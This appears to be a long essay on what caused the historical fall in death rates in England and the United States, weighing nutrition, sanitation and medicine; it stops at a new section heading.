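# What drove the historical decline in mortality, and what it implies for forecasts of AI's benefits

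## How far death rates fell and how causes are credited

Death rates in today's rich countries have fallen since the eighteenth century, roughly doubling the average length of life. Historians, demographers and economists broadly agree on the outline of that fall but still disagree about its causes. Food and incomes, sanitation, the spread of knowledge about disease, and medicine all have serious defenders. The disagreement matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because, if past gains in survival came mainly from one source, forecasters need to decide whether to expect AI's gains to come from the same one.

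### The measures

The usual measure of mortality is period life expectancy, which is how long people would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. To compute it, statisticians build a life table. They start with 100,000 imaginary newborns, apply that year's death rate for infants, apply the rate for one-year-olds to the survivors, and continue until nobody is left. Then they add up all the years lived and divide by 100,000. In the American table for 2024, 99,447 of the 100,000 reach their first birthday, 58,997 reach 80, and the average life lasts 79.0 years (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*).

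Because the group is imaginary, its life expectancy can swing from year to year in ways that real generations' lifespans do not. American life expectancy was 50.9 years in 1917, 39.1 in 1918 and 54.7 in 1919. The 1918 figure describes people who face the death rates of an influenza pandemic in every year of their lives. Babies actually born in 1918 did not live twelve years less than those born the year before. Likewise, 79.0 is not a forecast for a child born in 2024, who will grow old under the death rates of later decades.

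The infant mortality rate is the number of deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births. It was about 5.5 in the United States in 2024 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*). Infant deaths have a large effect on life expectancy at birth. If a quarter of children die soon after birth and everyone else dies at 60, life expectancy at birth is 45, even though nobody dies near that age. Saving all the infants would raise it to 60 without changing how long a ten-year-old can expect to live.

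Comparisons of death rates must also correct for age, since a population with many old people has many deaths even when it is healthy. Age-adjusted rates do this by holding the mix of ages fixed. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of deaths in the United States fell by 0.6 percent, while the age-adjusted rate fell by 3.8 percent.

### The size and timing of the decline

England has some of the longest records. Life expectancy there rose from 37 years in 1700 to about 41 in 1820, according to *The Determinants of Mortality*, a survey by Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006). It stayed at about 41 for half a century, the period of greatest industrialization. After 1870 it rose fairly steadily, to 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century and roughly 70 by 1950. Provisional figures for 2025 are 80 years for men and 83.8 for women, the highest on record, according to a July 2026 update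 to *What is happening to life expectancy in England?* (2018) by The King's Fund, a health think tank.

The United States has only fragmentary mortality data for the early nineteenth century. Haines (2001), in *The Urban Mortality Transition in the United States, 1800-1940*, thought 20 to 25 deaths a year per 1,000 people plausible, which was low by Western European standards. The national life expectancy series starts in 1900, at 47.3 years, a figure that covers only ten states and the District of Columbia. Life expectancy reached 68.2 years in 1950. Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, reported that the age-adjusted death rate fell again in 2025, to a provisional record low of 689.2 per 100,000.

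Global life expectancy started rising later but rose faster. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, the global average was 32 years in 1900, below England's level two centuries earlier, and 73 in 2023. Much of the catching up came after the Second World War. Cutler and colleagues note that some poor countries gained more than a year of life expectancy per calendar year in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s.

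The date when mortality began to fall is less settled than these figures suggest, and it affects how much credit each cause gets. One reconstruction of English parish records puts life expectancy in 1600 at the same level as in 1820, with a low point around 1750. On that reading, the eighteenth-century rise was a recovery, and the modern decline in mortality began around 1870. Dates for the United States also differ. Cutler and colleagues see a decline from about 1790, whereas Haines dates the sustained fall from about 1870, after decades in which death rates in the big cities had stagnated or risen. A cause that was strong in 1780 and weak in 1880 gets a large share of the credit if the decline began early and almost none if it began late.

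The quality of the data is also a problem. For Black Americans in 1900, records from the death registration states imply a life expectancy of about 33.5 years and an infant mortality rate of about 233 per 1,000 births. Estimates from a national census sample give 41.8 years and 170 per 1,000. Most Black Americans lived in the countryside, and the states that registered deaths were largely northern, so the two sets of estimates cover rather different populations.

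### Whose deaths fell, and from what

Death rates fell first among the young. Between 1841 and 1950, English life expectancy rose by 30 years at birth and by half as much at age ten. *Why do Death Rates Decline?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports a similar pattern in the United States, based on work by David Cutler and Ellen Meara. In the first four decades of the twentieth century, 80 percent of the gain in life expectancy came from lower mortality below age 45, mostly among infants and children. Between 1940 and 1960, the gains were spread fairly evenly across age groups. After 1960, about two-thirds came from lower mortality among people over 45.

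Infection accounts for most of this age pattern, because infants and small children are the most vulnerable to it. In 1848 infectious disease caused 60 percent of deaths in England, and by 1971 the death rate from it had fallen by 95 percent. Maeda (2017) found in *The Rise of the Current Mortality Pattern of the United States, 1890-1930* that infectious diseases killed far more Americans than degenerative ones until 1910, but fewer by 1930. Today heart disease causes 22.2 percent of American deaths and cancer 20.2 percent. In 1971 Abdel Omran named this shift from infectious to degenerative disease the epidemiological transition.

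Shares of deaths by cause can mislead because everyone dies of something. When fewer people die of infections, heart disease accounts for a larger share of deaths even if people's hearts are no less healthy. American mortality from cardiovascular disease has fallen by more than half since 1960, yet heart disease is still the leading cause of death. The older cause-of-death categories are also imprecise. Cutler and Meara attribute 32 percent of American deaths in 1900 to infectious disease, while a later count attributes about 40 percent in the early years of the century to respiratory and waterborne infections alone. Many of the remaining deaths fell under vague headings such as "all other causes."

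### The excess mortality of cities

Cities were long much deadlier than the countryside. Crowding spread infection, sewage contaminated water, and milk spoiled without refrigeration. In New Orleans, the extreme case, about 50 of every 1,000 residents died in an average year before 1860, and yellow fever killed more than 8,000 people in 1853 in a city of about 125,000. In 1900, life expectancy for white males was still only 44 years in American cities, compared with 54 in rural areas. By Haines's figures, that gap shrank to 7.7 years in 1910, 5.4 in 1930 and 2.6 in 1940. On the standard account, this urban penalty had therefore nearly disappeared by the 1940s.

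Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wrigley-Field (2020), in *Did the Urban Mortality Penalty Disappear?*, dispute this. They digitized deaths for every city and county that reported them, and found that the median city's death rate was 6 percent above the median rural area's in 1900 and 20 percent above it in 1936. The penalty disappeared only in the crude rates of the ten states with the oldest records. Crude rates don't adjust for age, so they made cities look healthier than they were, because cities had many young adults, whose death rates are low.

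That last objection doesn't apply to Haines's series, because a life table already calculates mortality separately for each age. But his series covers only white males, and it compares a handful of states in 1900 with the whole country in 1940. Some of the same researchers also found evidence on the other side. In *Rural/Urban and Racial Disparities in Infectious Mortality in the United States, 1922–1944*, Wrigley-Field, Saliba and colleagues (2019) found that rural mortality from infections already equaled or exceeded urban mortality in 1922. The evidence that the penalty narrowed looks solid for the states with early records, but it is still unclear when the penalty ended in the country as a whole, or whether it had ended by the 1940s.

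### How a study credits a cause

To say that clean water caused a third of the decline is to make a claim about a counterfactual: what would have happened to deaths had one cause been absent and the rest unchanged. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it in steps. They compare places or years with and without the cause to find its effect on the death rate. They multiply that effect by the change in exposure, meaning how many more people had clean water at the end of the period than at the start. Then they divide by the total fall:

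share of the decline = (effect × change in exposure) ÷ total fall

Suppose filtering a city's water cuts infant deaths there by 12 percent, and the share of people who drink filtered water rises from 20 to 70 percent. Filtration then reduces infant deaths by about 6 percent (0.12 × 0.5). If infant mortality fell by 60 percent over the same years, filtration accounts for only about a tenth of the decline, even if its effect is real and precisely measured.

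Tuberculosis killed 194 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 71 in 1930. The economists Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees report in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* that opening a state-run sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by an estimated 4 percent or slightly less. Even if every American had gone from having no such sanatorium to having one, a 4 percent reduction from the 1900 rate would account for only about 8 of the 123 fewer deaths per 100,000. They also estimated what the death rate would have been without any anti-tuberculosis measures, and concluded that the campaign had made no meaningful contribution to the decline.

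Many of these studies report effects in log points, a unit of proportional change used in regressions. A coefficient of -0.16 means a fall of about 15 percent, because *e* raised to the power -0.16 is about 0.85. Economists like log points because successive changes can be added. For example, two cuts of 10 percent take a death rate from 20 to 18 and then to 16.2. In logs, each cut is -0.105, and together they are -0.21.

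Any term in the formula can be wrong. The total fall depends on the starting date, and the effect of any one measure is hard to isolate because cities often built waterworks, cleaned up their milk and treated their sewage within a few years of one another. Some authors, most famously Thomas McKeown, have instead argued by elimination. They rule out the causes they can check and credit the decline to the one that remains, which therefore also gets credit for the effects of anything nobody thought to measure.

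### Why the shares need not add to 100 percent

Even with perfect data, the shares credited to each cause can add up to more or less than the whole decline. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people in a town die each year. Clean water alone would lower that to 18, and so would better food alone. Together they would lower it to 12, because clean water helps a child more when the child is well fed, and food helps more when the child is not constantly ill.

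The total fall is 8. If the water comes first, it gets credit for 2 deaths and food gets credit for 6. If the food comes first, the credit is reversed, although the town ends up with the same number of deaths. Under the counterfactual test, removing the water from the finished town would raise deaths back to 18, so water accounts for 6 of the 8, or 75 percent. Removing the food instead gives the same result, so the shares sum to 150 percent even though both calculations are correct. A researcher who asks what each improvement would have done alone gets 25 percent for each, and half of the decline appears to have no cause.

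Taking logs does not remove the problem. Each improvement alone lowers the log death rate by 0.105, but the two together lower it by 0.51. Splitting the credit evenly, at 4 deaths each, would make the shares add up, but only by convention. Improvements can also substitute for each other. If a family already boils its water, chlorine at the waterworks adds little, so removing either one alone does little harm and both appear unimportant.

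The interaction between food and disease in the example also occurs in practice. Cutler and colleagues point out that children with repeated diarrhea may digest less than 80 percent of what they eat, so clean water also improves nutrition. Two careful studies can therefore find different effects for the same kind of waterworks if one town was better fed than the other.

Causes also overlap when one works through another. A city builds a filtration plant because its engineers have learned that germs in water cause typhoid and its taxpayers can afford the plant. Preventing those deaths takes the knowledge, the money and the plant, so researchers studying incomes, ideas or water systems can each credit the same prevented deaths to the cause they study.

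The main historical positions differ partly in which of these links they emphasize. The McKeown thesis is that better nutrition and living standards, not medicine, caused most of the mortality decline. Defenders of sanitation credit clean water, sewers and safer milk, and the local governments that provided them. A third view, developed mainly by the demographer Samuel Preston, is that the main cause was knowledge of how to prevent disease, which spread between countries and let people live longer at any given income. Others emphasize medicine, citing vaccines, antibiotics and, since about 1960, the treatment of heart disease.

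## The case for food and rising incomes

Thomas McKeown, a physician who taught social medicine in Birmingham, spent two decades building the best-known case that food and living standards caused the decline in mortality. He first tried to explain why England's population grew from about 5.9 million in 1750 to 8.7 million in 1801. The usual explanation was that hospitals, midwives and inoculation against smallpox had lowered mortality. In a 1955 paper with R. G. Brown, McKeown agreed that mortality had fallen but doubted that eighteenth-century doctors had much to do with it. Hospitals may even have raised mortality, because patients caught infections there.

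McKeown then extended the argument to the nineteenth century in a 1962 paper with R. G. Record, and to the twentieth in *An Interpretation of the Decline of Mortality in England and Wales* (McKeown, Record and Turner, 1975). Two books followed, and in one of them, *The role of medicine* (1976), he questioned the assumption that health depends mainly on understanding how the body works and repairing it.

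### How McKeown arrived at nutrition

McKeown argued by elimination, starting from death certificates. England and Wales had registered deaths by cause since the late 1830s, so he could divide the fall in mortality among diseases and group the infections by how they spread. The table gives his death rates per million people, adjusted for age and sex, and each cause's share of the fall up to 1901.

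| Cause of death | 1848–54 | 1901 | 1971 | Share of fall to 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne infections | 7,259 | 5,122 | 619 | 44% |
| *of which* tuberculosis of the lungs | 2,901 | 1,268 | 13 | 33% |
| *of which* bronchitis, pneumonia, influenza | 2,239 | 2,747 | 603 | −10% |
| Water- and food-borne infections | 3,562 | 1,931 | 35 | 33% |
| Other infections | 2,144 | 1,415 | 60 | 15% |
| Noninfectious causes | 8,891 | 8,490 | 4,670 | 8% |
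| All causes | 21,856 | 16,958 | 5,384 | 100% |

By 1901 tuberculosis killed 1,633 fewer people per million each year than it had around 1850. This fall accounted for a third of the whole decline in mortality, as much as the fall in deaths from all water- and food-borne infections combined.

McKeown next compared the date of each fall with the date of the first effective treatment. Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, but McKeown held that effective treatment began only in 1947, with the antibiotic streptomycin. More than half of the fall in tuberculosis deaths between 1848 and 1971 had happened by 1901. He estimated that streptomycin cut tuberculosis deaths between 1948 and 1971 by 51 percent, compared with the earlier trend, but cut deaths over the whole period since 1848 by only 3.2 percent, because few people were still dying of the disease when the drug arrived.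 He gave real credit to only one medical measure in the nineteenth century, smallpox vaccination, and smallpox accounted for only about a twentieth of the decline in mortality.

McKeown accepted that the germ behind scarlet fever had become milder, but he found it biologically implausible that milder germs explained the general decline in mortality, since many unrelated organisms would have had to weaken at around the same time.

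The remaining explanation was sanitation. McKeown credited sewers, clean water and safer food with much of the fall in water- and food-borne disease after about 1870. But tuberculosis spreads mostly through the air, and sewers do not prevent that. Cities were also growing more crowded, so people were probably exposed to as many airborne germs as before. If exposure had not fallen and doctors could not cure the sick, people must have become better at surviving infection. He thought the most likely reason was that they were eating better, because farms were producing more food.

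McKeown and colleagues reasoned in the same way about the decline in mortality from 1901 to 1971. Fewer deaths from airborne infections accounted for about 45 percent of it, which they credited mainly to nutrition. Fewer deaths from water- and food-borne infections accounted for about 16 percent, which they credited mainly to hygiene. They thought medicine was probably the main influence on some other conditions, such as syphilis and appendicitis, but these made up a small part of the total. Since the airborne group was the largest, they concluded that nutrition was probably the major influence on the overall decline.

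### The American figures

John McKinlay, a sociologist, and Sonja McKinlay, a statistician, tested the medical half of this argument on the United States in *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (1977). They began with the overall death rate, adjusted for age and sex, which fell from 17.54 per 1,000 in 1900 to 5.39 in 1973. About 92 percent of that fall came before 1950, and medical spending began to rise steeply only after that.

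They then took ten infectious diseases that accounted for nearly 40 percent of the decline. For each one, they found the year when a drug or vaccine came into wide use and measured how much of the fall in deaths from that disease came afterward. Pneumonia accounted for 11.7 percent of the total decline, and 17.2 percent of its own fall came after 1935, when the first effective drugs became available. Multiplying the two shows that the fall in pneumonia deaths after 1935 made up about 2 percent of the total decline. Adding similar figures for influenza, diphtheria, whooping cough and polio raised this to about 3.5 percent, which they called a reasonable upper limit for the contribution of medicine. Only polio showed a visible break in its trend when the vaccine was introduced.

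This figure tends to overstate medicine's contribution because it attributes the entire fall in deaths after a drug or vaccine arrived to that drug or vaccine. But it also leaves out other possible contributions. It excludes tuberculosis, whose fall after 1950 would add a little over one percentage point. It dates medical action against diphtheria from 1930, when the vaccine came into wide use, although doctors had been treating patients with antitoxin since the 1890s. McKinlay and McKinlay also assumed that no specific medical measure had reduced deaths from heart disease, cancer or stroke, so the figure includes no fall in those deaths. It is therefore a rough estimate for a handful of drugs and vaccines, and I would not treat it as an upper limit on medicine's contribution.

 

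Even if the figure were several times larger, drugs and vaccines would not explain most of the decline before the 1930s. The McKinlays' reasoning is less reliable as a guide to later diseases. Kindig (2020) rejected the use of their paper by opponents of vaccination and pointed out that measles returns where vaccination lapses, but also suggested that, if Covid-19 followed the course of earlier epidemics, drugs and vaccines would have little effect on its overall decline. By most estimates, Covid-19 vaccines prevented millions of deaths.

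### Problems with arguing by elimination

McKeown offered very little direct evidence that people were eating better or that better food was keeping them alive, so his case depends on having correctly ruled out the other causes. Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, reported that most historians now accept his narrow claim that curative medicine did little to reduce mortality before the mid-twentieth century, but regard most of the rest of his argument as flawed.

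McKeown considered too few possible causes. Housing, personal hygiene and schooling improved in the late nineteenth century, and families had fewer children from the 1870s. Safer milk could also reduce tuberculosis, because some people caught it from the milk of infected cows, although it spread mainly through the air. Amy Fairchild and Gerald Oppenheimer, whose work Colgrove describes, argued that McKeown had paid too little attention to infection through milk and to the isolation of patients.

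The historian Simon Szreter made the most detailed attack, in 1988. He objected that "rising standards of living" lumped together higher wages, which come from economic growth, with clean water and decent housing, which often came from political fights over public spending. Szreter thought growth by itself had done harm by packing workers into badly built towns, and he gave local government much of the credit for the fall in mortality.

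He also reexamined McKeown's numbers. In the table, deaths from tuberculosis fall while deaths from bronchitis, pneumonia and influenza rise. If doctors had started to write "bronchitis" on death certificates where they would once have written "consumption", part of the recorded fall in tuberculosis was only a change in diagnosis. Subtracting the whole rise of 508 deaths per million from the fall of 1,633 would cut tuberculosis's share of the decline from 33 to 23 percent.

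Relabeling would not change the 44 percent of the decline that came from airborne infections, since both lines belong to that group. But McKeown could not credit all of that 44 percent to food, because he had attributed the fall in smallpox to vaccination and the fall in scarlet fever to a milder germ. Without smallpox, scarlet fever and diphtheria (his table combines the last two), airborne infections account for only about 26 percent of the decline. That is less than the share for water- and food-borne infections, whose decline he credited mostly to sanitation.

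### The dispute over tuberculosis

Much therefore depends on tuberculosis and on how well Victorian doctors could recognize it. At the end of the nineteenth century it killed over 60,000 people a year in Britain, more than any other disease, according to the Office of Health Economics booklet *Tuberculosis* (1962). A clinician complained in *McKeown's "The Role of Medicine"* (1977) that McKeown had treated tuberculosis diagnoses on death certificates as hard data, though even in 1920 they were far less reliable than modern ones.

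Sumit Guha defended the records in 1994, arguing that nineteenth-century doctors could tell tuberculosis from bronchitis, mainly because the two diseases killed people of different ages and tuberculosis deaths did not vary with the seasons. If he is right, relabeling was probably too rare to explain much of the decline.

Later work supports him on the size of the fall. Hinde and Harris (2019), in *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910*, calculated how much the fall in deaths from each disease added to life expectancy, allowing for the fact that people who escape one disease later die of another. Life expectancy rose by 9.05 years between the 1850s and the first decade of the twentieth century. The fall in deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs accounted for 2.25 of those years, or 25 percent. Waterborne diseases and typhus accounted for 17 percent, scarlet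 fever for 13 percent and other lung diseases for 6 percent. The remaining 39 percent fell under "other causes".

Szreter had also argued that McKeown got the timing of the tuberculosis decline wrong. Hinde and Harris found a steady fall from the 1850s, with some signs that it sped up after the 1860s. Their figures for other lung diseases are harder to reconcile with McKeown's view. Death rates from these diseases rose between the 1850s and the 1870s and did not start to fall until after the 1880s. If better food was helping people survive airborne infections in general, it is odd that deaths from bronchitis and pneumonia started to fall thirty years later than deaths from tuberculosis.

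Hinde and Harris divided England and Wales into 588 areas and found that death rates from tuberculosis differed little between town and country and fell almost in parallel. Towns received most of the sanitary spending, so if that spending had been the main cause of the decline, tuberculosis should have fallen faster there. The pattern fits better with a cause that operated across the whole country, which could be diet but could also be a change in the germ. The historical demographer Robert Woods preferred the second explanation, though he had no direct evidence for it.

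The American campaign against tuberculosis contributed little to the fall in deaths from the disease. Anderson, Charles and Rees reached this result by comparing more than 500 municipalities between 1900 and 1917, NBER reports. Reformers had persuaded states and cities to ban public spitting and shared drinking cups, disinfect patients' homes, and require doctors to report cases. Apart from state sanatoriums, only compulsory reporting seems to have reduced deaths, and only modestly. The study does not establish the main cause of the decline, and better food, better housing, a weaker germ and growing immunity all remain possible.

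### Fogel's evidence from food supplies and body size

The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure the effect of nutrition directly. He first estimated how much food was available, using records of farm output and household budgets. He estimated that the poorest tenth of the French labor force near the end of the eighteenth century did not get enough calories for regular work. Populations survived on so little food partly because adults were short and thin, and small bodies need less energy.

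Fogel linked body size to mortality using a study by Hans Waaler of well over a million Norwegians measured in the 1960s and 1970s. Waaler had found that short people died at higher rates than tall people, and that very thin and very heavy people died at higher rates than those in between. Fogel applied these death rates to estimates of the average height and weight of French men at several dates, then compared the predicted fall in mortality with the actual one. If the predicted fall is 20 percent and the actual fall is 40 percent, for example, body size accounts for half of the decline.

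In his Nobel lecture, published in 1994, Fogel reported that changes in height and weight explained about 90 percent of the decline in French mortality between roughly 1785 and 1870, and about 50 percent of the decline over the following century.

These numbers are not estimates of the share due to food. Height depends on net nutrition, which is what a child eats minus what the child loses to work and illness, and Fogel distinguished this from diet. If a town cleans up its water, its children will have less diarrhea and grow taller, and Fogel's method will attribute the resulting fall in deaths to body size. The method also assumes that being short carried the same proportional increase in the risk of death for a man in eighteenth-century France as for one in twentieth-century Norway. That is hard to check because the two lived among very different diseases.

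Roderick Floud and colleagues found that the average height of British men rose among those born between about 1750 and 1820, fell among those born between 1820 and 1860, and then recovered. This pattern roughly matches the course of mortality, including its long stall in the middle of the nineteenth century, but not the continuous improvement that McKeown described. Either food or disease could have caused these changes in height.

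There is now better evidence that food can protect people against tuberculosis. In a randomized trial in India, Anurag Bhargava and colleagues (2023) gave extra food to the families of tuberculosis patients. Confirmed tuberculosis of the lungs was about half as common in these families as in families in comparison areas, where only the patients received rations. So the mechanism McKeown proposed is real. But his argument also depends on how much Victorian diets improved, which the trial cannot show.

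### Births, wages and aristocrats

McKeown's account of the eighteenth century has held up worst. He rejected the idea that England's population grew because people were having more children. He argued that most extra births would be to mothers who already had large families, and that so many of these babies would die that the population would hardly grow.

E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield tested this in 1981 with baptism, marriage and burial records from parish registers. They found that people had begun to marry earlier and fewer stayed single, and that the resulting rise in births contributed more to population growth than the fall in deaths did. McKeown, as Colgrove recounts, had already objected that parish records were too fragmentary to trust. But he had no death records by cause for the period, and had projected his nineteenth-century findings backward. The parish registers imply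 that mortality fell much less in the eighteenth century than McKeown had thought, so there was less of a decline for better food to explain. They do not undermine his analysis of the years after 1850.

Wrigley and Schofield also compared mortality with wages. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, living standards sometimes rose while mortality got worse, and sometimes fell while it improved. One likely reason is that economic growth drew people into towns, where they were exposed to more infections. This could have hidden any benefit from higher wages, which makes such a benefit difficult to confirm or rule out.

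English peers had plenty to eat, yet until well into the eighteenth century they lived no longer than ordinary people. If food was the main protection against infection, they should have lived much longer. *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* re-examines this evidence, which compares the families of dukes with the general population, and notes that other scholars think health inequality began earlier. Dukes are a small and unusual group, and the way they fed their infants may have offset some of the benefits of wealth. Still, their lifespans suggest that a good diet was not enough by itself to protect people from the infections of the time, although hunger could have been killing the poor.

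### The narrower claims that defenders make

Few scholars now defend the McKeown thesis in its original form. In *Public health, nutrition and the decline of mortality*, Harris (2004) offered what he called a qualified defense, covering England and Wales from about 1750 to 1914. He argued that nutrition was one of several key factors, which often interacted. This claim is easier to believe than McKeown's, partly because it does not require ruling out sanitation, but it is harder to test because it does not imply that food accounted for any particular share of the decline.

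Responding to Colgrove in 2002, the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan defended the broader claim that social conditions matter for health. They worried that researchers might reject this claim if they decided McKeown was simply wrong. They argued that the more deaths that deliberate measures such as vaccines and clean water prevent, the more it matters who has the money, knowledge and connections to benefit from them. Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, use this idea to explain why richer people still live longer than poorer people even though the diseases that kill people have changed.

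The argument also persisted for political reasons. McKeown wanted health services to spend less on high-technology cures and more on prevention and care. Others concluded from his work that if economic growth improves health without anyone intending it, governments can spend less on health overall. Colgrove notes that the thesis became famous in the 1970s, when confidence in medicine was low and medical costs were rising.

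Link and Phelan's theory concerns the gap in mortality between rich and poor at a given time, so it does not support McKeown's explanation of the decline. That gap can stay the same for a century while death rates fall in both groups for reasons other than food or income.

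## The case for sanitation and local government

In *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, Szreter blamed rapid industrial growth for the half-century stall in English life expectancy that ended around 1870. He argued that mortality fell once local governments had the legal powers, voter support and cheap loans they needed to build waterworks and sewers.

### Why towns waited until the 1870s

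Migrants moved to the industrial towns faster than anyone laid drains or water pipes for them. Edwin Chadwick, who had largely designed the harsh Poor Law of 1834, noticed that illness was forcing workers onto poor relief. In an 1842 report he proposed piping clean water to every home and carrying liquid waste out of the city through sewers. Chadwick wrongly believed that the smell of rotting matter caused disease, but the sewers he proposed would still remove excrement.

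Parliament passed a Public Health Act along these lines in 1848. Local property owners would have had to pay for the works through the rates, a local property tax, and most refused. Those who could afford it moved their families to the suburbs instead. By 1854 a campaign in defense of local self-government had driven Chadwick out of office, and towns built little of what he planned until after 1870.

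Szreter attributes the change mainly to politics. Between 1867 and 1884 Parliament quadrupled the number of men who could vote and introduced the secret ballot. Working men who paid no rates could now outvote the shopkeepers who had blocked spending. In Birmingham, Joseph Chamberlain showed that municipal spending could win elections. He had the town borrow heavily to take over local monopolies, then used their profits to pay for health and social services, and other cities followed.

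Public Health Acts passed between 1866 and 1875 required towns to provide clean water and sewage disposal and offered them cheap finance, according to Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022) in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*. Local authorities' requests for government loans at below-market rates rose from under £1 million a year between 1858 and 1870 (£11 million in total) to about £3 million a year between 1871 and 1897 (£84 million in total). These figures are Szreter's, as quoted by Harris and Hinde (2018) in *Sanitary investment and the decline of urban mortality in England and Wales*. Even so, some towns invested late because they had trouble raising money, according to *Interest rates, sanitation infrastructure, and mortality decline in nineteenth-century England and Wales*.

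The timing fits Szreter's argument, since life expectancy started to rise in the 1870s, both nationally and in the towns. But incomes were rising in the same decades, so timing alone can't separate the effect of sanitation from that of higher incomes.

There is also evidence against part of the first half of the story, in which industrial growth made towns deadlier. Historians often blame worsening water for the long stall in life expectancy. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor (2018), in *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866*, used deaths in the cholera epidemics of 1831–32 and 1848–49 to measure how much sewage was getting into each town's water. The northern manufacturing towns should have had the worst cholera if industry had fouled the water, but they did not stand out. They may still have been deadly for other reasons, such as crowding.

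### How contaminated water spreads disease

People catch cholera, typhoid, dysentery and most kinds of diarrhea by swallowing traces of an infected person's excrement. These traces spread through drinking water, unwashed hands, contaminated food and flies that move between excrement and the kitchen. The biologist Paul Ewald collected historical outbreaks in which investigators had identified both the germ and the likely source. Aidt and colleagues reproduce his figures, some of which appear here.

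| Infection | Deaths per 100 cases | Share of outbreaks spread by water |
|---|---|---|
| Asiatic cholera | 15.7 | 83% |
| Dysentery (*Shigella dysenteriae*) | 7.5 | 80% |
| Typhoid | 5.8 | 74% |
| Toxin-producing *E. coli* | under 0.1 | 20% |
| *Campylobacter* | under 0.1 | 11% |
| *Salmonella* other than typhoid | under 0.1 | 2% |

The deadliest infections spread mainly through water, while the milder ones, which kill mostly babies and the elderly, spread mainly in other ways. A clean water supply should therefore greatly reduce cholera but have much less effect on ordinary diarrhea.

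Pipes and sewers each do less alone than together. If a town pipes in clean water but leaves excrement in pits behind the houses, flies and children's hands can still reach it. Sewers remove the excrement, but they need a good supply of water to flush them, and most towns at first emptied the untreated sewage into rivers, which left anyone who drank downstream worse off.

Piped water can also spread infection, and a contaminated waterworks can harm a whole city rather than just the users of one well. In 1892 Hamburg's waterworks supplied contaminated river water, and the city suffered a severe cholera epidemic. Neighboring Altona drew from the same river but filtered its water and escaped the outbreak (Gallardo-Albarrán 2024, *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*).

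### British estimates from debts and accounts

Nobody kept consistent records of how many households in each English town had clean water or a sewer, so researchers have had to use financial measures instead. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in those measures.

*The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861-1900* (Chapman 2018) gives the largest estimate, that investment explains about 30 percent of the decline in mortality over that period. Chapman measured investment by the outstanding debts of about 900 town authorities, which he matched to death rates in registration districts, the areas for which officials published deaths. Districts with more debt per person had higher mortality, probably because unhealthy towns had more reason to build, so he compared changes within each district from one decade to the next. Deaths fell more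 where debt rose more.

Chapman thought this figure was too low. If a town borrows because it expects more disease, its death rate may stay level when it would otherwise have risen, and the benefit won't show in the data. To get around this, he used each district's debt in the previous decade to predict its current debt, and estimated the effect from the predicted part alone. The estimated share rose to between 45 and 60 percent. The method requires that earlier debt affected current deaths only through current infrastructure. Chapman gives several reasons why that might be false and advises against relying on the precise figure.

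The share may also be too high because Chapman multiplied his estimated effect by the whole debt of the 1890s, not just the increase since the 1860s. He did this because he regarded the 1860s as the start of the public health movement, but Liverpool and Manchester undertook ambitious water schemes in the 1850s and 1860s. Those schemes could explain a later fall in deaths only if their benefits were still growing.

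Harris and Hinde object to using debt at all as a measure of spending on sanitation. Outstanding debt depends on how quickly a town repays its loans, and it includes borrowing for other purposes, such as gasworks and trams. By Chapman's own figures, after 1884 about a quarter of the debt was for water, a quarter for sewers and an eighth for streets. Harris and Hinde instead compiled a series of the loans themselves from 1817 to 1914, which gives the year each was approved and often its purpose. They found no obvious link between a town's loans and the fall in its death rate. They also point out that typhus and typhoid, like tuberculosis, declined at similar rates in towns and in the countryside.

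The comparison was informal, however, and covered only a few areas in detail. Towns also spent loans years after getting approval for them, which makes any pattern harder to see. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of sanitation.

Aidt and colleagues tried to measure the waterworks and sewers more directly. They used town accounts to add up actual spending on each:

capital this year = capital last year + new spending − wear and tear

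They set wear and tear at zero in their main estimates, because towns paid for maintenance out of a separate budget. They also found death counts for the towns themselves rather than for registration districts, which often included a good deal of countryside. Wolverhampton's district had twice the population of the town.

Better measurement meant a small sample, the 16 largest towns outside London. Between 1880 and 1909, sewers accounted for about 13 percent of the fall in their death rates. Spending on water had no clear effect of its own, but sewers reduced mortality more in towns that had also invested in water. The data for four northern towns (Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester and Salford) go back to 1845. In those towns, investment in water was associated with lower infant mortality until the mid-1880s, but the link was much weaker afterwards. The first clean supply seems to have brought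 most of the benefit. Later spending often just kept up with population growth or bought out a private company that had already laid its pipes.

The gap between 13 percent and 60 percent comes from differences in measures and methods, not the choice of towns. In a project report for Cambridge's Keynes Fund, the Aidt team reported that they could reproduce Chapman's result in their own 16 towns by using total debts, registration districts and ten-year averages, as he had. With their own measures and annual data, they at first found no significant effect of water or sewers. The sewer effect appeared in their later paper, which used five-year periods. The results deserve some caution because they depend so much on the method.

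The two estimates also measure different things. The 13 percent is for sewers alone, with water held constant, after cholera had gone. The borrowing Chapman studied also paid for paving, parks, baths and some housing, all of which Szreter would count among the achievements of local government. It seems plausible that the combined share for water and sewers lies between the two estimates, but no one has measured it well.

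The evidence is mixed on whether councils deserve the credit for clean water. Five of the 16 towns still bought their water from private companies in 1911, and Aidt and colleagues saw no obvious difference in typhoid between towns with public and private supplies. But Gallardo-Albarrán cites work by Brian Beach, Werner Troesken and Nicola Tynan, who found that public takeovers of waterworks explained nearly 20 percent of the fall in English typhoid between 1869 and 1910.

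### The infants who kept dying

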